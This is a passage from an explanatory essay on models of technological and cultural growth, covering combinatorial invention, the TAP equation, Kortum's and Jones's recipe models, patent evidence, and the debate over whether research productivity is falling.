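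The first period of stasis lasted about 1.5 million years, or 60,000 generations of 25 years each. The oldest known site of the Oldowan, a tradition of striking sharp flakes from a hand-held stone, dates from about 2.9 million years ago, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. This may mean that knowledge survived for a very long time without leading to much else. But if the simplest tools were within the zone of latent solutions, each generation could have reinvented them, and the record would look just as continuous.

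The number of steps needed to make a tool is a better measure of complexity than some older evidence. *Complexity and technological evolution* objects that two studies often cited as proof of growing complexity didn't measure it. One counted outstanding scientific contributions, and the other showed that inventions such as the electric motor built on earlier ones. Paige and Perreault did measure complexity, but only in stone tools. Wood and fibre seldom survive, so crafts that used them may have advanced earlier. And a tool that takes 18 steps to make isn't necessarily more useful than one that takes seven.

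The cause of the rise can't be identified from the record, although its date can. Winters and Charbonneau think the most plausible explanation is that selection on both culture and problems gradually strengthened, which in their model can turn long stagnation into accelerating growth. But a change in the brain or in social life could produce the same pattern. The long stasis does show that even a plateau of a million years need not be permanent.

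### Models and physical limits

Models like these are good at showing that a proposed cause isn't enough. Winters and Charbonneau argue that earlier models favoured open-ended growth by design, because their culture grows forever if people add useful traits faster than they lose them. Once culture has downsides and has to fit changing problems, most simulated societies fail, and all of them fail when change is random and there is no selection.

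Winters and Charbonneau stopped their runs at 10,000 digits, so their results don't prove that simulated growth would have continued, let alone that growth in the real world is unlimited. They also assumed that each new digit in the problem string offers the same additional resources as the last. If each digit instead offered half as much as the one before, all of them together would never be worth more than twice the first, while maintaining culture that fits poorly would still take more resources as it became more complex. The researchers acknowledge that equal returns are a simplification and suggest that other formulas could help explain long-term stagnation.

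Their model also leaves out the growing burden of learning that Aghion, Jones and Jones described for researchers. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* treats this burden as a constraint on culture in general. Specialisation can ease it because nobody has to learn everything, but a society then depends on having enough specialists. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* cites a study by Ben-Oren and colleagues in which specialisation increased a population's repertoire but could make it more vulnerable to a sudden fall in numbers.

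Borg and colleagues define open-ended evolution as a process with no limits set in advance on the novelty it can generate. This definition describes the process and not the resources it uses, so a culture could meet it and still run out of something it needs, such as energy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would exceed the sunlight reaching the Earth in roughly 460 years. Further growth in capability would then have to come from better uses of the same energy or from energy collected elsewhere in space.

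## How combining ideas multiplies their number

Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. n ideas make n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many ideas give roughly a hundred times as many pairs. The possibilities grow far faster if inventors can combine any number of ideas at once. Each idea is then either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2^n subsets (counting the empty one and the single ideas). Ten ideas have about a thousand subsets, and a hundred have about 10^30. One more idea adds only n new pairs, but it doubles the number of subsets because it can join every existing one.

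If new ideas kept arriving in proportion to the number of pairs of existing ideas, φ in the idea production function would be about 2, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Whether new ideas could arrive that fast depends on how many combinations work and on who tests them.

### Weitzman's model

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) based a model of economic growth on combinations of ideas. He compared inventors to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Many crosses fail, but some succeed, and those new varieties are then used in further crosses.

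*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs produce a useful new idea. Inventors test all 4,950 pairs and gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield another 61 ideas. Later rounds follow the same rule.

| Ideas at the start of the period | Untested pairs | New ideas |
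|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 |

The stock grows by 40 to 50 per cent in each of three periods, then by 90, 219 and 874 per cent in the next three.

The outcome depends heavily on how many ideas a society starts with. Each new idea can pair with every existing one, so at a success rate of 1 per cent it leads to about one further idea when there are 100 to pair it with, and to fewer when there are less than 100. A society that began with 40 ideas would gain about eight, then three, then two, and would stop at about 55 once it had tested every pair. Recombination therefore doesn't guarantee open-ended growth, even if the success rate never falls.

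A society that gets past this point can have more pairs than it can test, and its pace then depends on researchers, laboratories and money. In the period after the last row, its inventors would have to test 176 million pairs. Weitzman's main conclusion is that the capacity to process potential ideas into usable form, not the supply of them, ultimately limits growth. If the society could test only 10,000 pairs per period, it would gain 100 ideas each time, however many pairs there were. If its testing capacity grew in proportion to its stock of ideas, the stock would grow exponentially, as it does when φ is 1.

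### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that could come next, given what already exists. Nobody could have built the Space Shuttle before rocketry, for example. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used an equation based on this idea to explain the Industrial Revolution. It is now called the TAP equation, after the theory of the adjacent possible. In a simple form that Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analysed, it is

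M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ α^i · C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of items, such as tools or goods, at step t. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and α^i is the proportion of those combinations that yield a new item during the step. This α is unrelated to the copying loss in Henrich's model. With α = 0.01, one in 10,000 pairs and one in 1,000,000 groups of three yield a new item at each step.

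If the sum includes only combinations of two or more items, the number of items added in a step simplifies to

(1 + α)^M − 1 − αM

| Items | Added in one step, α = 0.01 | Growth in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 4.3 | 2.2% |
| 500 | 139 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 2,100% |

A system that starts with ten items takes nearly 1,800 steps to reach 100, then fewer than 90 more to pass 1,000. From exactly 1,000 items, it reaches about 22,000 in one step and nearly 10^95 in the next, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same rule, with the same α, produces both the long slow stretch and the sudden rise. Growth speeds up because a big collection contains so many large combinations that many succeed even though each is unlikely to. In the idea production function, φ itself rises from about 2.4 at 100 items to about 10 at 1,000.

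In Steel and colleagues' version of the model, people can also make a new item by modifying a single old one. They calculated that a system with ten items and the same α would take about 242 steps on average to reach infinity, compared with nearly 2,000 without modification. At ten items, modification produces more than 95 per cent of the growth, and combination overtakes it only at about 130 items.

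They then gave each item a 1 per cent chance of disappearing at each step. Of ten simulated runs, seven exploded and three died out. They proved that a system with such losses must eventually either explode or die out, so it can't settle at a stable size as Henrich's populations do.

### Why the continuous version reaches infinity

The equation above adds a finite number of items at each step, so M never becomes infinite. In a continuous version, a new item can enter combinations as soon as it appears. With α = 0.01, each wait for a new item eventually becomes about 1 per cent shorter than the last. Waits that keep shrinking by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total, as the doubling times did for φ = 1.5. A continuous system with 1,000 items would reach infinity in about 0.005 of a step.

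The blow-up is more abrupt if every combination has the same chance of success, whatever its size. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) show in *The TAP equation* that each new item then at least doubles the rate of growth, so the wait for the next item at least halves. If all combinations succeed, a system that starts with 2 items has 3 after one step, then 7, 127 and about 10^38. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives when the blow-up happens in a continuous version, where each extra starting item halves the time remaining.

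Cortês and colleagues also studied a case in which modifying single items was much easier than combining them. The number of items grew exponentially for about 200 steps and then exploded, with no sign in the earlier curve that it would. If technology worked this way, a long record of steady growth would not rule out an explosion. It would not be evidence for one either, since ordinary exponential growth looks the same.

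The historical evidence for the equation has a similar weakness. Koppl and colleagues argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a takeoff. Steel and colleagues point to world output over the past 2,000 years, which was nearly flat until about 1850 and then rose sharply, but any process with φ above 1 can produce a curve of roughly this shape. They acknowledge that a standard growth model would also fit if mass production, international travel and computing had raised the rate of invention over a century or two. They reply that those changes were themselves products of recombination, which is reasonable but makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

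### Circuits built from simpler circuits

The economist W. Brian Arthur describes new technologies as being built from earlier ones. In 1912, engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with existing circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and both were used in the radio transmitters and receivers that led to broadcasting. Amplifiers and oscillators were already useful before broadcasting, so engineers did not have to get from the vacuum tube to broadcasting in one step.

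In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested whether such intermediate uses matter. Their technologies were logic circuits, whose output a computer can check for every possible input. As Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, it would be hard for a computer to judge whether combining papermaking with the Haber process, which makes ammonia, did anything useful.

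The program began with one component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it randomly wired together as many as 12 components and compared the resulting circuit with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. It kept a circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or that did the same job more efficiently. It could use that circuit as a single component in later steps.

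When given a short list of needs that led towards addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. This circuit adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 255. Circuits with the same number of inputs and outputs can behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways, so random wiring had practically no chance of producing the adder directly.

One of the needs on the list was a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed it, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The program also did worse when they replaced intermediate needs with random ones of the same size, because a random circuit seldom contains patterns that a more complicated one can reuse. A long and varied list also slowed the search, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder.

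All these runs had an enormous number of possible combinations, so that number can't explain why only some succeeded. In the successful runs, useful circuits were close enough together for a random search to get from one to the next. Arthur and Polak supplied the needs that made these intermediate circuits useful, whereas a society has to discover which problems are worth solving. The experiment shows that combination can build complex things when suitable intermediate needs exist, but not how often such needs arise.

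The number of circuits in use sometimes fell, even though the number ever invented could only rise. A better circuit could make an old one obsolete, along with the components that only the old one had used. Capability improved each time this happened.

### Combinations in the patent record

Researchers can use patents to count real combinations. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin (−243 °C) in measuring and testing devices. A code marks a new component the first time it appears on a patent, and a set of codes marks a new combination the first time it appears on one.

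Seventy-seven per cent of the patents have at least two codes. Patents with only one code fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent now. New codes accumulated about as fast as patents until around 1870 and then slowed sharply, but new combinations of codes did not slow down. About 60 per cent of patents introduce a new combination and 40 per cent reuse an existing one, and Youn and colleagues found that this ratio had hardly changed in almost 200 years.

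The way the patent office assigns codes may partly explain the slowdown in new ones. When the office creates a code, it also applies it to earlier patents that fit, so a component can appear in the data decades before examiners recognised it as distinct. A new combination of codes doesn't show that an invention is useful, since many patented inventions never find a buyer.

The existing codes make nearly 13 billion pairs and far more larger sets, so inventors are in no danger of running out of combinations. But they reuse some combinations much more often than they would if they chose at random. In a preprint of the study, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) also found that, among patents with several codes, the proportion whose codes all came from a single broad class fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War. It has since risen to about 50 per cent, so inventors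 have turned back towards combining closely related technologies, even though the possible links between distant fields have multiplied.

These results fit Weitzman's limit better than they fit the TAP equation. The number of patents grew roughly exponentially and the number of new combinations grew in proportion, while the number of possible combinations grew much faster. The TAP equation can produce exponential growth, but only while modifying single items matters much more than combining them. That condition is hard to reconcile with the fact that most patents combine several technologies.

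### Fixed success rates and the number of inventors

Critics can object that the TAP equation counts items regardless of their value. Bicycle designs that differ only in colour would all count, and each could be combined with other items. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) instead treats ideas as draws from a probability distribution, so their quality matters as well as their number.

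The more serious problem is the fixed success rate. At 1,000 items and α = 0.01, about 2,600 of the 21,000 additions in a single step come from the 2.6 × 10^23 possible combinations of exactly ten items. The equation assumes that people find these few good combinations within one step, as reliably as when they had only a handful to examine.

Defenders of the equation have answers to some of this criticism. Steel and colleagues describe inventors as testing combinations and accumulating only those that work, so useless ones never enter the count. The equation also assumes that the success rate falls as combinations get larger, which *Biocosmology* (2022) justifies by presuming that larger combinations are harder to find and test. A steeper fall only delays the blow-up. In one set of calculations by Cortês and colleagues, a system that started with two items blew up after 18 steps when each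 extra component cut the success rate tenfold, after 144 steps when it cut the rate a hundredfold, and after 1,392 when it cut the rate a thousandfold. The blow-up doesn't depend on huge combinations either. When Steel and colleagues limited combinations to four items, it took about 250 steps on average, close to the 242 they had calculated without a limit.

These answers show that the blow-up still occurs under many changes to the success rate, but they do not resolve the main difficulty. In every version, a given pair has the same chance of success whether people have a thousand other pairs to test or a trillion. A larger collection therefore gets more testing without using more resources, which Weitzman thought was impossible in an economy.

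Obsolescence can also prevent the blow-up. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) modelled inventions that become less likely to enter new combinations as newer inventions accumulate. If this likelihood falls exponentially, only a roughly fixed number of recent inventions remain usable. The total number of inventions then grows faster at first, but eventually grows by the same number each period.

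If old inventions fade more slowly, growth depends on how many of them inventors combine at a time. Then φ equals k(1 − γ), where k is the number of inventions in a combination and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly they fade. With γ = 0.5, combining two inventions at a time gives exponential growth, and combining three gives a blow-up. Real technologies seem to fade at different rates, since engineers still build wheels into new machines but seldom use vacuum tubes. In the model, even free and unlimited testing would not be enough for an explosion if most old inventions stopped being useful.

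Cortês and colleagues recognise the problem of testing. For future work, they suggest a version of the equation in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions a society can generate and test. Such a limit could turn the blow-up into exponential or even slower growth, depending on how fast the number of inventors grew. Without it, the TAP equation better describes how quickly possibilities multiply than how quickly people can turn them into working technology.

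## How the value of the best idea grows with the number tried

The TAP equation gives the number of new items but not their value. Often only the best one matters. Once engineers have a good way to make ball bearings, the worse ways they tried add nothing to what they can do. Some economists therefore treat the value of each combination, or recipe, as a random draw from a distribution, and ask how the best value found so far increases with the number of draws.

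How quickly the value of the best idea grows with the number tried depends on the upper tail of the distribution of values, which describes how rare very high values are. Human height has a thin tail, so the tallest person in a big city is only slightly taller than the tallest person in a small town. Wealth has a fat tail, so the richest person in the city may be many times richer than the richest person in the town.

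In an exponential distribution, the simplest one with a thin tail, recipes become rarer by the same factor with each fixed increase in value. In a Pareto distribution, the standard one with a fat tail, they become rarer by the same factor each time the value doubles. The chance that a recipe's value exceeds x is then proportional to x^(−β), where a higher β means a thinner tail. (This β is unrelated to the β that measures spread in Henrich's model.) With β = 2, doubling the value makes recipes four times as rare.

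### The best of K recipes

Suppose recipes have an exponential distribution and the average one is worth one unit. The tenth recipe that someone tests has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, since any of the ten could equally well be the best. When a recipe does set a record, it beats the old one by one unit on average, however high the old record was. The expected value of the best of K recipes is therefore

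1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.577

Henrich's equation for the best of N learners contains the same expression, because the Gumbel distribution he used has an exponential upper tail.

There are 2^n possible recipes from n ingredients. The table gives the expected value of the best recipe as a multiple of the average recipe's value.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, thin tail | Best recipe, fat tail (β = 2) |
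|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 | 907 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 | 929,000 |

Going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of recipes by about a million. Under the thin tail, the best recipe only doubles in value, because each new ingredient adds about 0.69 units. Under the fat tail, each new ingredient multiplies the best value by 1.41, so the value grows exponentially, as the number of recipes does.

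### Two ways to get steady growth

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) used random draws to explain why patent counts had stayed flat even though the number of researchers had risen sharply. In his model, researchers draw production techniques at random and patent any that are better than those in use. As the existing techniques improve, fewer draws beat them, so it takes more researchers to produce the same number of patents.

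Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, showed that a constant flow of patents brings steady growth only if new techniques are drawn from a Pareto distribution. *Innovation as a search process* derives the average improvement in that case as 1/(β − 1), where β is the distribution's shape parameter. The average is 25 per cent if β is 5, however good the existing techniques are. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of the total number of draws, divided by β.

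If each researcher makes a fixed number of draws per year, this is the idea production function with φ = 1 − β. Since β is positive, φ is always below 1, and a fat tail alone can't produce self-sustaining acceleration. With β = 2, doubling the best value takes four times as many draws in total. The explosion in the last column of the table happens only if people test every recipe.

The result also changes if discoveries improve the distribution itself. *Innovation as a search process* gives a version in which the worst technique that researchers consider improves in proportion to the best one in use. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate, as when φ is 1. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones defends a fixed distribution by saying that it covers the values of all possible technologies, past and future. On this view, the smartphone was in the distribution before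 the semiconductor existed, but nobody could have invented it then because an ingredient was missing.

Jones was uncomfortable assuming a Pareto distribution and wanted to restore combinations, which Kortum's model leaves out. He supposed that researchers evaluate every recipe they can make from N ingredients. Under an exponential tail, the best recipe then improves in proportion to N, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity eventually does too. Recombination can therefore produce an astronomical number of possible recipes while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

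Growth is steady for many common distributions, but not for all thin-tailed ones. With a normal distribution (the bell curve), productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. With a Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail, productivity rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, the growth rate keeps rising. Steady growth therefore still depends on an assumption about the tail, though Jones's assumption differs from Kortum's.

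### Faster search and a faster supply of ingredients

Suppose a society with 40 ingredients can test only one in a thousand of its possible recipes, and the values of those recipes have an exponential tail. Its best recipe is worth about 21.4 units. If new instruments then let it test every recipe, the best value rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 units, to 28.3. Each new ingredient still adds 0.69 units, as it did before. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, the instruments bring forward about 11 years of progress but do not speed up later progress.

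The gain is 6.9 units regardless of the society's size, so it matters less as technology advances. It nearly doubles the best value for a society with 20 ingredients but raises the best value by less than 3 per cent for one with 400.

A faster supply of ingredients has a much larger effect than the instruments. Over a century, the society that never gets the instruments goes from 21.4 units to about 195, and the one that gets them reaches about 201. A society that keeps testing one recipe in a thousand, but whose ingredients grow by 4 per cent a year, reaches nearly 1,400.

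The higher growth rate has to last, however, because a single batch of new ingredients is another one-off gain. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients follows the idea production function with φ below 1, so a tool that made every researcher twice as good at finding ingredients would have the same temporary effect on growth as a single jump in research effort.

Under a fat tail with β = 2, testing a thousand times as many recipes multiplies the best value by 32. This gain doesn't shrink in importance as technology advances, and it equals more than 170 years of growth at 2 per cent a year. But it is a one-off gain, because later percentage growth is no higher than it would otherwise have been. Faster search produces lasting growth only if search keeps getting faster.

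| Change | Thin tail | Fat tail (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times as many recipes tested, once | adds 6.9 units | multiplies the best value by 32 |
| Total number tested doubles every year | adds 0.69 units a year, so percentage growth fades | 41 per cent growth a year |
| Ingredients grow by 2 per cent a year and people test a fixed share of recipes | about 2 per cent growth a year in the long run | the growth rate itself keeps rising |

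### The cost of testing

In Jones's model, researchers who already have 40 ingredients and add one more must evaluate another 1.1 trillion recipes. Jones offers several reasons why they might manage this. Perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, and people can dismiss bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at once. Chess grandmasters often find the best move among a vast number of possible lines. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. In a simple version of the model, the number of recipes that beat the existing best grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher would have a constant number to study closely.

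The last defence is weaker than it looks, because researchers don't know in advance which recipes will set records. The other defences work only if people can recognise bad recipes with almost no effort, and get better at it as the number of recipes grows. If a laboratory can run only a fixed number of tests, its initial screening must become twice as selective with every new ingredient. A grandmaster's skill shows that people can ignore most of a large set of options, but not that their selectivity can keep doubling.

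If the number of tests instead grows by a steady percentage each year, as it might when research budgets grow, the value of the best idea rises by only a fixed amount each year under an exponential tail. Weitzman's limit on processing then constrains growth, and steady percentage growth in the best idea's value again requires a Pareto tail.

The cost of testing also determines when to stop searching. Suppose a test costs a thousandth of the value of an average recipe. Under an exponential tail, testing stops being worthwhile once the best recipe so far is worth about 6.9 times the average. If tests become a thousand times cheaper, this stopping point rises to 13.8 times the average. Under a Pareto tail with β = 2, it rises from 250 to 250,000 times the average, because people would use the cheaper tests to search for much longer. Cheap testing is therefore far more valuable when tails are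 fat.

When combining ingredients takes effort, increasing their supply may no longer be the best way to raise growth. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) studied patented anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into functional groups, the small chemical units that determine its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and 13 per cent contained a new group. Those with new groups were worth more on average, judging by stock-market reactions and later citations.

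In Teng's growth model, subsidies for finding new ingredients raise growth strongly but temporarily, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. This is nearly the opposite of what Jones's model suggests. In Teng's model, firms must invest to turn ingredients into products, and new ingredients become harder to find as the known stock grows. In Jones's model, new ingredients yield new recipes without further investment. Teng's policy result comes from a model fitted to one class of drugs, but it shows that the effect of a subsidy depends heavily on whether ingredients or the means of combining them are scarce.

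### Choosing what to test

Jones's calculation treats the values of recipes as independent, but real recipes that differ only by a pinch of salt taste much the same. If recipes came in groups of a thousand near-copies, testing a whole group would be little better than testing one member, and the best value would be 6.9 units lower under the exponential tail. Jones expects his result to hold if the similarity between recipes fades quickly enough as they share fewer ingredients.

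Similarity between recipes also helps, because it lets people learn from earlier attempts. If recipes were independent, researchers would learn nothing from a thousand failures about what to try next. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a search in which a predictive model, human or AI, gives each combination a probability of success. The researcher tests the most promising combination first and works down the list. The search ends when a test succeeds, or when the next candidate is too unlikely to succeed to justify the cost of testing it.

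Under certain conditions, better predictions of which candidates will work make success more likely and the search shorter. But laboratories may need to invest in more testing to benefit. A laboratory that tests candidates one at a time can stop at the first success, so it gains more from faster tests than one that tests them all at once.

Their model has a fixed set of possible designs, so it describes the gain from searching that set better. A perfect guide that let a laboratory skip the worst 99.9 per cent of recipes would make each test as good as a thousand unguided ones. With an exponential tail, that adds 6.9 units to the expected best value, the same one-off gain as before. The guide could contribute to lasting growth if it kept improving, or if it also helped people find new ingredients.

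Drug researchers already use guides of this kind. In molecular docking, a computer estimates how well each molecule in a library fits a target protein, and chemists then test some of the best. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes algorithms that recover most of the top-scoring molecules while docking only a fraction of the library. In theory, such methods could reduce the work by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 or more. If scores had an exponential tail, a laboratory that used a reduction in that range to search a proportionally larger library would raise its best score by 9.2 to 11.5 units.

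### The shape of real tails

Docking gives unusually direct evidence because researchers can see the scores of all the molecules they try, not only the best ones. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that scores improve with the logarithm of library size. An exponential tail predicts this pattern. The review also warns that larger libraries contain more molecules that score well only because of flaws in the scoring. When a test is imperfect, a longer search finds more false positives as well as more good candidates.

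Laboratory results suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and yielded more potent compounds, although the team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

Whether this tail counts as thin depends on the scale. Docking scores are rough estimates of binding energy, and binding strength rises exponentially with that energy. An exponential tail in energy is therefore a Pareto tail in binding strength. Neither scale measures how much a drug helps patients, since one that binds a thousand times as tightly doesn't cure a thousand times as many people.

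Financial returns from inventions look much more unequal. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) examined patents, start-ups and new drugs. The top tenth of 772 German patents accounted for 88 per cent of their total value, and the top tenth of new drugs for about half of theirs. A lognormal distribution fitted most of the data best. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) agree about the overall shape but argue that the extreme values follow a fatter tail. They estimate the tail's index, which corresponds to β, at about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for patent citations.

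These data describe the rewards from inventions that people chose to patent or fund, not the values of all the recipes they might have tried. Markets can also make rewards more unequal than the inventions themselves. Scherer and colleagues found that the share values of technology companies that had gone public grew further apart between 1987 and 1995. But chance alone may not explain the inequality, because when the researchers simulated firms with equal profit potential and typical risks of failure, the top tenth earned only 24 per cent of the profits.

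The estimates for financial returns can't be the β in Kortum's model, because a β below 1 would make productivity grow faster than the total number of draws. If that number grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent, as in the baseline of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* but without duplicated research, β must be about 3.2. This is within the range for citations, though citations measure influence on later inventors, not productivity.

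Patent counts offer another test of the two models. When growth is steady, Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of record-setting ideas, while Jones's predicts a rising flow because each record is a smaller percentage improvement than the last. Kortum set out to explain a flat trend in patenting, but that trend did not last. Jones notes that the US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019 and that Kortum's model would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, which did not happen. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase in patents. But patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before much of the legal change, and counts of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the century.

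This evidence only moderately favours Jones's model, because breakthrough patents were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002 without a matching rise in growth. The model also predicts that productivity differences between firms will shrink towards zero, and Jones acknowledges that the differences that persist need another explanation.

The lognormal fit is also awkward for Jones. If recipe values were lognormal and researchers evaluated every recipe, productivity growth would have kept accelerating as ingredients accumulated. He calculates that steady growth with lognormal values would require the number of recipes tested to grow faster than exponentially but much more slowly than the number of possible recipes. If the financial data even roughly reflect the underlying values, people have tested only a tiny and shrinking share of possible recipes.

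## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

From 1971 to 2014, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a pace known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report similar trends across the US economy and conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Other economists reply that companies find ideas as easily as they did in the 1970s but the economy gets less growth from them.

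The two sides agree about most of the data but disagree about what counts as an idea and why more research hasn't brought faster growth.

### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years later it takes 400 researchers to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

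The effective number of researchers is total research spending, including equipment, divided by the average income of male graduates. This gives the number of people the money could have hired. In an example from Clancy's review of the evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, as does one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

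The table shows some results from the 2017 working paper. The last column gives the paper's estimates converted into φ, the returns parameter in the idea production function.

| What researchers improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Time for research productivity to halve | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 13 years | −2.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 10 years | 0.8 |
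| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 11 years | −3.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7-fold | 16 years | −2.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose instead | 1.9 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 4-fold | 6 years | −0.1 |

For the economy as a whole, technology means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Its growth rate fell by a little less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity, the growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Most of this fall comes from the increase in research, which brought no extra growth, and only a small part from the well-known slowdown in growth.

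The size of the decline depends on what counts as relevant research. The chip estimate ranges from a factor of 8, on the most conservative count, to about 350 if only Intel's research counts. The crop figures include research on pesticides and other crop protection. If only research on better seeds counts, effort on corn rose 23-fold instead of fivefold, and research productivity fell for cotton too.

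Medicine has no obvious measure of progress like chip density. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year showed little trend, although research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Some drugs matter far more than others, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated how many years of life medical progress had saved and divided by the number of publications. In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006 this had fallen to just over one. But the ratio had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, and when they counted all cancer publications instead of trials, research productivity fell by only a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. Doctors may also publish more of their trials than they used to, which would exaggerate the decline.

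The company data cover many more industries but measure ideas less directly. Bloom and colleagues measured a company's growth by its sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. On average across these measures, a company needed about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to grow at the same rate. Clancy points out that a company can also grow by entering a larger market, with no change in its technology.

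### What the decline implies for φ

Research productivity in this sense falls whenever φ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows. For chips, research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so 1 − φ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8. For the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while technology grew by about 1.5 per cent, which gives a φ of −2.4.

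Chips therefore have the mildest diminishing returns of the industries in which research productivity fell, even though the fall was steep. A team of constant size would take about 15 per cent longer to double chip density each time. This compounds to roughly an 18-fold slowdown only because the industry went through more than 20 doublings. For the US economy, each doubling would take more than ten times as long as the last.

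Growth can still stay constant if research effort keeps rising. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year, and dividing that by 1 − φ, which is 0.2 for chips, gives the 35 per cent annual growth of Moore's law. Across the economy, 1 − φ is larger, so the 4.3 per cent annual growth in research effort gives technology growth of about 1.3 per cent a year. If economy-wide effort grew by only 1 per cent a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3 per cent a year.

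These values of φ are rough. The figure for cotton would imply explosive growth from a fixed number of researchers, which nobody expects. Bloom and colleagues also assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). When they set λ to 0.75, the halving time for the US economy rises from 13 years to 17. The baseline in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies a φ of −1.4 rather than their −2.4, mostly because it allows for duplication. Without duplication, it would imply −2.2.

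### Percentages or amounts

Some critics object to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Clancy illustrates the objection with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields started at about 100 bushels per acre, so annual growth slowed from 1.5 per cent to about 1 per cent as they rose. Bloom and colleagues would count this as a fall in research productivity, but the critics think researchers who add the same number of bushels each year are as productive as ever.

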